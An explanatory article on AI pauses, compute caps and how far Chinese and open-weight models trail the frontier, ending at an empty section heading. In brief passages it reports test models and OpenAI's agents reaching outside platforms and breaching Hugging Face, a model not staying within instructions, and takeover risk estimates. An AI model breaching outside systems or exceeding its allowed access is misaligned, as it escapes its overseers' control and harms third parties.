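# Catch-up by open and rival developers as a reason for AI leaders not to pause

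## What a pause, a compute cap and the frontier are

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) is a halt to the training of more capable models, by one developer or by several together. It concerns the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Supporters of a pause want time to find out whether these systems are safe and to protect them against theft and misuse. A common reason for refusing to pause is that other developers would keep training, so a company or country that stopped would lose some or all of its lead.

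Pausing became a practical question in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported security incidents in which test versions of their models had reached outside platforms over the internet. OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable systems, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay that Common Dreams quoted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

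### Training compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. Most of this adjustment has traditionally happened in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. Inference is running the finished model for users.

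Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, and so measures the speed of a chip.) For pretraining there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or fragment of a word in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of the same year, activates only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Meta's figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such numbers, put xAI's Grok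 4 of 2025 at roughly 5 × 10²⁶. The leading American companies have for years kept the figures for their best models to themselves, so outsiders have to estimate them.

Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can perform 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. One chip would need more than 3,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Twenty thousand would need about 58 days if none ever stood idle, and considerably longer in practice.

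A compute cap is an upper limit on the computation that anyone it covers may use to train a model. Two existing laws set compute thresholds that are not caps, since a developer that crosses one takes on extra duties, such as reporting, but may go on training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Californian law of 2025 defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶.

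### The frontier and how to measure it

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached. It moves when a developer builds a better model, whether or not the public can use it. For instance, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions. Public rankings can therefore lag behind the frontier by weeks or months.

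Capability has no natural unit, so researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems in areas such as coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark results into a single score for each model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that drew on 39 benchmarks. Researchers can state the gap between two models in index points, or in months, by counting how long ago the best model at the time was at the level the weaker one has now reached.

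A single benchmark can be badly misleading. In Moonshot AI's own tests, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a benchmark of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that nobody had independently checked the result. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines many benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. A combined index reduces the effect of one flattering test, but it is still affected by weak benchmarks and any scores that developers report about themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues note that when US government testers checked leading models independently, many performed differently than in their developers' own results.

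### Open weights and distillation

A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or of a cloud company working with it. Customers send it questions and receive answers, and the developer can refuse a request, change the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Many people reserve the stricter term "open source" for models whose developers also publish their training data and code, which few do.

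Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of an open release. Moonshot first offered the model through its own services, then put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone may now run it without Moonshot's involvement, but doing so takes very powerful hardware because the model has around three trillion parameters. Even if Moonshot later paused training, people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the model and train it further.

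Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model's reasoning is visible, the developer can train on that too. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so an ordinary customer account may be enough. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is contentious. Many observers believe that Chinese developers have gained a good deal this way, though several of those developers deny it. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious customers.

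### Leaders and followers in late 2026

A leader is a developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is one that is behind the frontier but still advancing. Three American companies lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos is reserved for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to general use a day later, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month and presents it as its frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

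The order among the three changes from week to week. When Carbon came out, the Hindustan Times reported its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 59, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and the older GPT-6 Astra at 57. By late November, Tom's Hardware listed Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best Chinese model at 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so the earlier and later scores are not directly comparable.

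Two more American companies, Meta and xAI, train large models but trail the first three. In the November standings, Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 50 points and xAI's Grok 4.7 had only 34, well below Moonshot. The main Chinese followers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai, maker of the GLM models), Alibaba with its Qwen models, and the electronics company Xiaomi. France's Mistral is the best-known European follower. Mistral was the only developer outside China and the United States among the top 25 in a December 2025 ranking of open-weight models reproduced by Meinhardt and colleagues.

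Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping categories that are easily confused. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, but Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 only as a closed service, and the American company Thinking Machines Lab publishes open weights. An agreement between the United States and China would cover Alibaba's closed model but not the open models of Mistral, a French company. A rule against releasing weights would restrict open models from any country where it applied, but would not stop Alibaba from offering its closed one.

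### Who stops and who continues

People use "pause" loosely for at least four different measures. They place very different burdens on leaders and followers.

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops training more capable models while everyone else may continue. The plainest case is OpenAI's halt in 2026, when the company stopped training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. No rival was obliged to wait. Anthropic took a milder step when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay, as InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

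The effect of such a halt depends on what it covers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so a developer that stopped only pretraining could still release better models for some time.

A joint pause among leaders stops several companies at once and leaves the followers free. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sketches one in which the US government would require American frontier companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside customers. Since training needs the same chips, no company could train a frontier model, and any chips the customers did not need would stand idle. The group acknowledges that companies could still stockpile training data beforehand and keep making inference more efficient. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to stop together, as would Meta and xAI if the law counted them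 as frontier companies, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral could carry on. This would be a joint pause among American companies but a unilateral one by the United States. Arguments about "unilateral" pauses often go wrong because the two sides have different parties in mind.

A universal compute cap sets the same limit on training compute for every developer, which can stop a leader from scaling up while a follower still has room to do so. Suppose all governments enforced a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per model. A company whose last model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could not train another of that size. A follower whose largest run used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3's did, could still train a model with about thirty times as much compute. Capability would also keep improving under the cap, because better algorithms and data let a developer get more out of the same number of operations.

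Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability without halting it. In the AI Futures Project's main example, companies would have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The publication rule is there because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would pay for the computing and then have to share the findings with its competitors. Auditors with access to company systems would check how the computing power is divided, and the government could tighten or relax the required shares according to a measure such as the ECI. thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested a different measure, the perplexity of its base models (roughly,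 how badly they predict text).

Other versions of pacing delay the use of new models to develop better AI. Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies could use a model for such research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, according to InfoCom.

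The literature does not draw a sharp line between pacing and pausing. The AI Futures Project treats a temporary pause as the simplest form of pacing, to last until a country has rules under which training can resume. The difference still matters for followers, because any progress narrows the gap with a paused leader, but a follower gains on a paced leader only by moving faster than the leader's reduced speed. Domestic pacing would slow American companies without limiting Chinese ones. International pacing would cover both, but it would require inspections that both governments trusted.

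## The argument that catch-up deters leaders from pausing

President Trump opposes slowing AI because the United States is ahead of China and "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026). Written out in full, the argument that leaders will refuse to pause for fear of losing their lead has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Followers outside or beneath the pause keep improving. (A follower is outside a pause that does not apply to it, and beneath a compute cap if its own training runs are still smaller than the limit.)
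2. They improve fast enough to close the gap before the pause ends.
3. Leaders lose something they value when the gap closes.
4. That loss is greater than what the pause gains them.
5. Therefore, leaders will not join the pause.

The argument works only if all four premises are true, which depends on how long the pause lasts and whom it covers. It may succeed against a two-year American pause but fail against a two-month one, or against a treaty that China has signed.

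### What would refute each premise

Followers might stop improving because they join the pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, one speaker proposes a treaty with China and the other keeps objecting that America cannot stop alone. Alexander complains that hardly anyone wants America to stop alone. He quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which is "primarily asking for an international pause" and wants China to sign the treaty. Anyone who uses the first premise against such a proposal has to show that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and then cheat. If the Chinese government accepted inspections of its data centres, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

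Followers might also be unable to keep improving on their own. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter post, describes a tension between the common claims that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese companies make progress by copying American models. If copying accounts for most of that progress, a pause in the United States would slow China too. The post suggests measuring how much of each foreign release comes from the public capabilities of American models, but acknowledges that the evidence so far is limited.

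Once someone has measured the gap between leaders and followers and the speed of each, they can calculate whether the followers would catch up in time. If the gap would last longer than the pause, the second premise is false.

Companies and countries stand to lose different things when a rival catches up. A company mainly risks its customers and revenue, so the third premise would look weak if companies usually kept both after a rival matched their models. A government is more likely to worry about military power and influence. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism.

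Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier*, argues that the real American advantage is computing power, in which the United States leads China by about nine to one. It could therefore run many more AI researchers and workers than China even if the two countries' models were equally good. If Parrack is right, a country could lose its lead in model quality and still keep much of the power that made the lead valuable.

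A leader then has to weigh its loss against the benefits of pausing, chiefly more time to make AI safe. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and at around 40% under strict safety rules that still keep the United States ahead of China. A leader who believed these numbers would expect the rules to reduce the risk by 35 percentage points. Refusing them would make sense only if the leader valued what it gave up at more than 35% of what it would lose in a takeover. If the rules reduced the risk by just one point, giving up more than 1% of that value would be reason enough to refuse.

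People who agree about the value of a lead can still disagree about whether to pause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, David Manheim, who took part in a 2023 online debate on pausing, concluded that the participants disagreed mostly because of their predictions rather than their values. Companies also have a weaker incentive to pause than countries do, because a company that pauses loses the sales itself but shares any reduction in risk with everyone else.

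A leader that paused while its followers carried on would be the most direct evidence against the conclusion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was forced to pause training after its own AI agents breached Hugging Face. So leaders do sometimes pause alone, but this pause was too brief for a follower to close a gap of several months, which makes it weak evidence about how leaders would treat a longer one.

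### Drawing level and passing

Catching up can mean convergence, where a follower draws level with a leader, or overtaking, where the follower passes it. A unilateral pause permits both, because a follower that draws level has no reason to stop there.

If a compute cap applied to every developer, a follower such as DeepSeek could scale up to the limit but could not pass the leaders by using more compute. It might not even match a leader that had trained a larger model before the cap took effect. It could get ahead only by finding better algorithms, which the leaders could look for too. A cap on measured capability would prevent it from getting ahead that way as well.

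The open letter that started the public debate in 2023 proposed a nominally universal limit of this kind. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A developer with weaker models could have complied and still kept training until it matched GPT-4.

Statements by leaders do not always distinguish between rivals catching up and rivals overtaking them. Amodei has argued that a slowdown must not allow Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A well-enforced universal cap could meet that condition. According to the same article, he also said that democratic countries need to maintain their lead, which is a stricter condition. A cap that let Chinese companies draw level would not meet it, even if no Chinese company overtook an American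 one.

### How long the gap takes to close

A simple model shows how the length of a pause, the size of the gap and the speed of each side fit together. It measures capability in months of progress at the old frontier pace, meaning the pace before the pause. Let:

- G be the gap at the start, in months
- p be the leader's speed during the pause, as a fraction of the old frontier pace
- s be the follower's speed during the pause, as a fraction of the same pace.

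After t months, the leader has advanced by p × t and the follower by s × t. The remaining gap is therefore:

gap after t months = G − (s − p) × t

If s is greater than p, the gap reaches zero after:

G / (s − p) months

If the two speeds are equal, the gap stays as it is. If the follower is slower than the leader, the gap widens.

The table uses a gap of seven months, which is roughly how far Chinese models have trailed on average.

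| Leader | Follower | p | s | Months until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | Keeps the old frontier pace | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Stops completely | Moves at half that pace | 0 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Moves at half pace | Moves at 80% of that pace | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 23 |
| Moves at half pace | Moves at half pace | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

A pause shrinks the leader's lead even if it ends before the follower catches up. If the follower starts seven months behind and keeps advancing at the frontier's pre-pause pace, a three-month pause cuts the gap to four months. With a one-year pause, the follower catches up after seven months and ends the year five months ahead.

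When the leader slows down without stopping, the time a follower needs to catch up is very sensitive to small differences in speed. If the leader moves at half pace, a follower at 70% would need 35 months to catch up, and a follower at 90% would need less than 18. Nobody can currently predict a follower's speed that accurately, so forecasts of catch-up are much less certain when the leader slows down than when it stops completely.

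The same arithmetic can also set a safe length for a pause. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until just before AI becomes dangerous and then stops for slightly less time than its lead. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. In this example, the leader stops completely and the follower advances at the frontier's old pace. Alexander notes that the leader might not know when AI was about to become dangerous or how large its lead was, so supporters of the idea recommend being very conservative about both.

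### What the model leaves out

In the model, the follower's speed, s, is fixed whatever the leader does. But followers learn from leaders, so s may fall when p falls. It could also rise, because governments outside a pause might invest heavily in AI to get ahead while they had the chance, as the researcher Nora Belrose warned in the 2023 debate.

Estimates of the gap usually rely on the dates of models' public release. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the lead. With a gap of nine months, the first three results in the table become 9, 18 and 30 months.

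The leader's speed is also hard to predict from the rules of a pacing scheme. A company that gives up half its compute may not slow to half its pace. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so ChinaTalk expects companies to fall behind less than the size of the cut suggests.

Catching up may become harder as followers approach the frontier, because they have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such followers have to get more out of each operation. If they run out of ways to do so, their progress will slow before they reach the leader, and a calculation that assumes a constant s will give too early a date for catching up.

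The gap also varies by area. According to ChinaTalk, China appears to be closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. A follower could catch up in agentic coding and start using its models to speed up its own research while still trailing on a combined index.

Finally, the formula covers only the period of the pause. A leader that stops training can still collect data, buy chips and plan its next model, and may progress unusually fast when it resumes.

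### The argument in the 2023 debate

The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. Nine days later, it answered the catch-up objection in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable. The institute also accepted that AI companies might want to pause but feel competitive pressure to continue, and suggested that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

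Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). He instead wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss suitable guardrails, according to the South China Morning Post.

The companies did not pause. Six months after the letter, its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

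In a discussion hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism, Belrose described several ways countries outside a pause could gain on those inside it. Developers could rent computers abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety could work remotely for foreign companies. As those countries caught up, political pressure to end the pause would grow, so their progress would in effect limit how long it could last. Astral Codex Ten adds that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause, so they would lose ground to those that care less.

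*Careless talk on US-China AI competition* (Sourbut, 2023) criticised a safety organisation's newsletter for its coverage of the rivalry and warned that discussing it without nuance could be dangerous.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano believed that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe if it also covered the production of some computing hardware. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because AI development could move to laxer jurisdictions and chip makers would keep producing hardware, which could lead to faster "catch-up growth" later. Catch-up growth here means that AI progress as a whole speeds up after a pause and returns part of the way to its earlier trend, not that a follower gains on a leader.

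One reader replied that Silicon Valley was already close to the world's laxest jurisdiction for technology, and asked which other places were ready to take its talent and hardware. Christiano answered that if the West paused, any country that did not pause would be much laxer by comparison. He agreed that moving development abroad would meet a lot of resistance and that an American pause would slow AI materially. He was unsure how much of the lost progress would be made up afterwards, and mentioned 10%, 50% and 90% as possibilities. Another commenter rejected the hardware argument, saying that companies buy and fund new chips because they are training larger models, so a pause would also reduce the supply of hardware.

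A large rebound would make a pause less useful for safety, since the pause would gain the world less time. The leader would also lose less of its lead. Suppose a leader with a seven-month lead stops for six months while a follower keeps the old frontier pace, which reduces the gap to one month. If the leader then quickly recovered 10% of the progress it had missed, the gap would grow to 1.6 months. Recovering 50% would widen it to four months, and recovering 90% would widen it to 6.4 months, almost the original lead.

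## How far open and Chinese models trail, and what a gap in months means

A seven-month lead can mean that the frontier was at the follower's current level seven months ago (a backward-looking gap) or that the follower will need seven months to reach today's frontier (a forward-looking gap). Most published figures are backward-looking, because researchers can calculate them from existing models, while forward-looking figures require a forecast.

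The two gaps are equal if leader and follower move at the same steady speed, but a pause drives them apart. Suppose a leader stops on 1 January with a follower seven months behind, and the follower keeps the old frontier pace. By 1 April the follower has reached the level at which the frontier stood on 1 September. That is seven months ago, so the backward-looking gap has not changed. But the follower now needs only four more months to draw level. If the follower moves at half the old pace, the two measures go in opposite directions:

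| Months since the leader stopped | Full pace: backward gap | Full pace: forward gap | Half pace: backward gap | Half pace: forward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 8 |

In the half-pace case, the backward-looking gap grows until the follower draws level, then drops at once to zero. Anyone who watched only that gap would wrongly think the lead was growing. A leader considering a pause needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long it can stop before the follower catches up.

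### Forward-looking gaps, past and predicted

Once a forward-looking gap has closed, researchers can measure it exactly. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it on the ECI until May 2024, 14 months later, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In the scores that Epoch AI (2026) published the following May, the first Chinese models to score above it date from 20 April 2026, more than eight months after its release. The leaders kept releasing new models throughout both periods, so followers had newer models to learn from than they would have in a pause.

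For gaps that are still open, the best available figures are extrapolations. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, so its backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then at the frontier, scored about 161. A Chinese model would reach that level in March 2027 if Chinese models as a group stayed on their trend, or in late December 2026 if Moonshot stayed on its own steeper trend.

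scaling01 counts from the launch of Mythos Preview in April and so reports forward-looking gaps of 11 and 8.6 months. A leader deciding whether to pause in mid-July would have had less time, since three of those months had already gone. It could have expected Chinese models to draw level in five to eight months. The Mythos score is itself uncertain, because Anthropic published only its own version of the index and others had to convert it.

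### Measurements of general capability

The ECI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It chooses the values that best reproduce all the observed results under the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. With these measures, Epoch can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks, while accounting for how hard each benchmark is.

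Epoch AI measures the gap between the US and China by taking the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and finding the last day on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 in data through December 2025. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the counting rule because the frontier moves in jumps. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older. No American model was clearly better than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so GLM-5.1 trailed by less than five months under Epoch's rule. Counting from the first American model at that level, GPT-5, gives a gap of eight months.

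Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones. Its October 2025 analysis found an average lag of three months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year, by scaling01's estimate, and at that rate would need about seven months to gain 8. An open model can therefore match the closed frontier of four months ago and still need considerably more than four months to reach today's.

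Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so an average lag of seven months for Chinese models seems hard to reconcile with one of three or four months for open models. Much of the difference probably comes from the period before July 2024, which Epoch's US–China average includes. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that Chinese open models trailed by notably more than open models in general before that date, and have trailed by about as much since.

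The LessWrong analysis used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. It set a series of thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, DeepSeek R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. By spring 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions.

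The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, putting it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a statistical method like the ECI's on results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, which covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was closer to the older GPT-5 in other areas. It also warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The LessWrong result on private benchmarks suggests that eight months is not an outlier.

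By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index stated that the gap "has effectively closed" and that the US and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that the American lead shrank from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The 1,300 figure looks wrong. If 39 points is 2.7%, top scores are around 1,450, and a gap of 1,300 would have left the best Chinese model with a score close to zero.

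The more serious problem is that a percentage gap in scores is a poor measure of the gap in time. On the ECI, 2.7% would be about four points, which took OpenAI roughly four months to gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Measurements of cyber capability

In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reported that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in their ability to attack computer systems. The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. On these, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best models of February. The longer figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. On one of them, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got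 as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also warns that its cyber results don't show the gap in other capabilities. The results also don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores. On 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On a 32-step network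 attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the leading models 28.5, though Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

These results are compatible with a backward-looking gap of only a few months. When the frontier has just jumped, a follower can match models released a few months ago, before the jump, and still be far behind the newest ones.

### Why the estimates differ

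Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails depend on who measures. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (McGuire, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind. AISI estimated a gap of five months on narrow cyber tasks and more than seven on simulated networks, while CAISI estimated eight months.

Estimates of the gap depend partly on which tasks are tested. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models do relatively well at both. Of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement, 24 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*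 reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

Another reason is that a model can score higher on a benchmark than its general ability justifies. Test questions sometimes end up in the training data, which is called contamination. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark by training it on similar problems and keeping whatever raises the score. Both are easier when the questions are public, which would explain why the gap on private benchmarks is almost twice as large.

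However, flaws in the private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its models' scores. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. The true gap on general tests could be somewhat below 8 to 10 months.

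Even a clean benchmark score may not reflect how useful a model is in practice. The LessWrong post suggests, in what it calls speculation, that the gap is larger in real work than on any benchmark, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, similarly believes that open models can look strong but generalise less well than proprietary ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in the comparison. scaling01 adds that Kimi K3 still reasons less efficiently than American models, a difference that benchmark scores do not include.

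Nearly all the measurements use public release dates. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before its launch on 7 April, though it is unclear whether the February version was identical. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, but that figure is its author's personal estimate.

Only the difference in holding times should count. If American companies held models for three months and Chinese ones for one, the true gap would be two months larger than the gap between release dates. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for another month. An allowance of one to two extra months seems reasonable, though it will change as companies alter their release policies. A leader considering a pause should include those months in its lead, because followers haven't caught up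 until they match its best internal model.

### The trend through 2026

The gap in general capability narrowed sharply between early 2024 and January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data in which the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Since R1, the better measurements mostly show the gap holding steady or slowly widening. The LessWrong analysis shows that it has grown on both public and private benchmarks. Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from three months to four, and CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening. The Decoder reported that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant up to the spring. None of these changes is large, and a different counting rule alone could shift the gap by a month or two.

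Cyber capability is an exception. The lag AISI measured fell from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

A Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, reported in the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), also found that the gap had narrowed rapidly. The best Chinese model was 3% behind in October, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The analysis relied on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. One benchmark is too little evidence to overturn the broader indices. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that claims that China is catching up have nevertheless persisted.

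By late November several reports pointed towards a wider gap. Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and Tom's Hardware now suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It gave two main causes: the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had made their models harder to distil. Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because of the tighter rental rules.

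The nine-month gap is a projection of what these restrictions might do, and nobody had yet measured a gap that large on a broad index. The most recent measurement in the same article is Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate leaves out the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

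## How fast algorithms improve under a fixed compute cap

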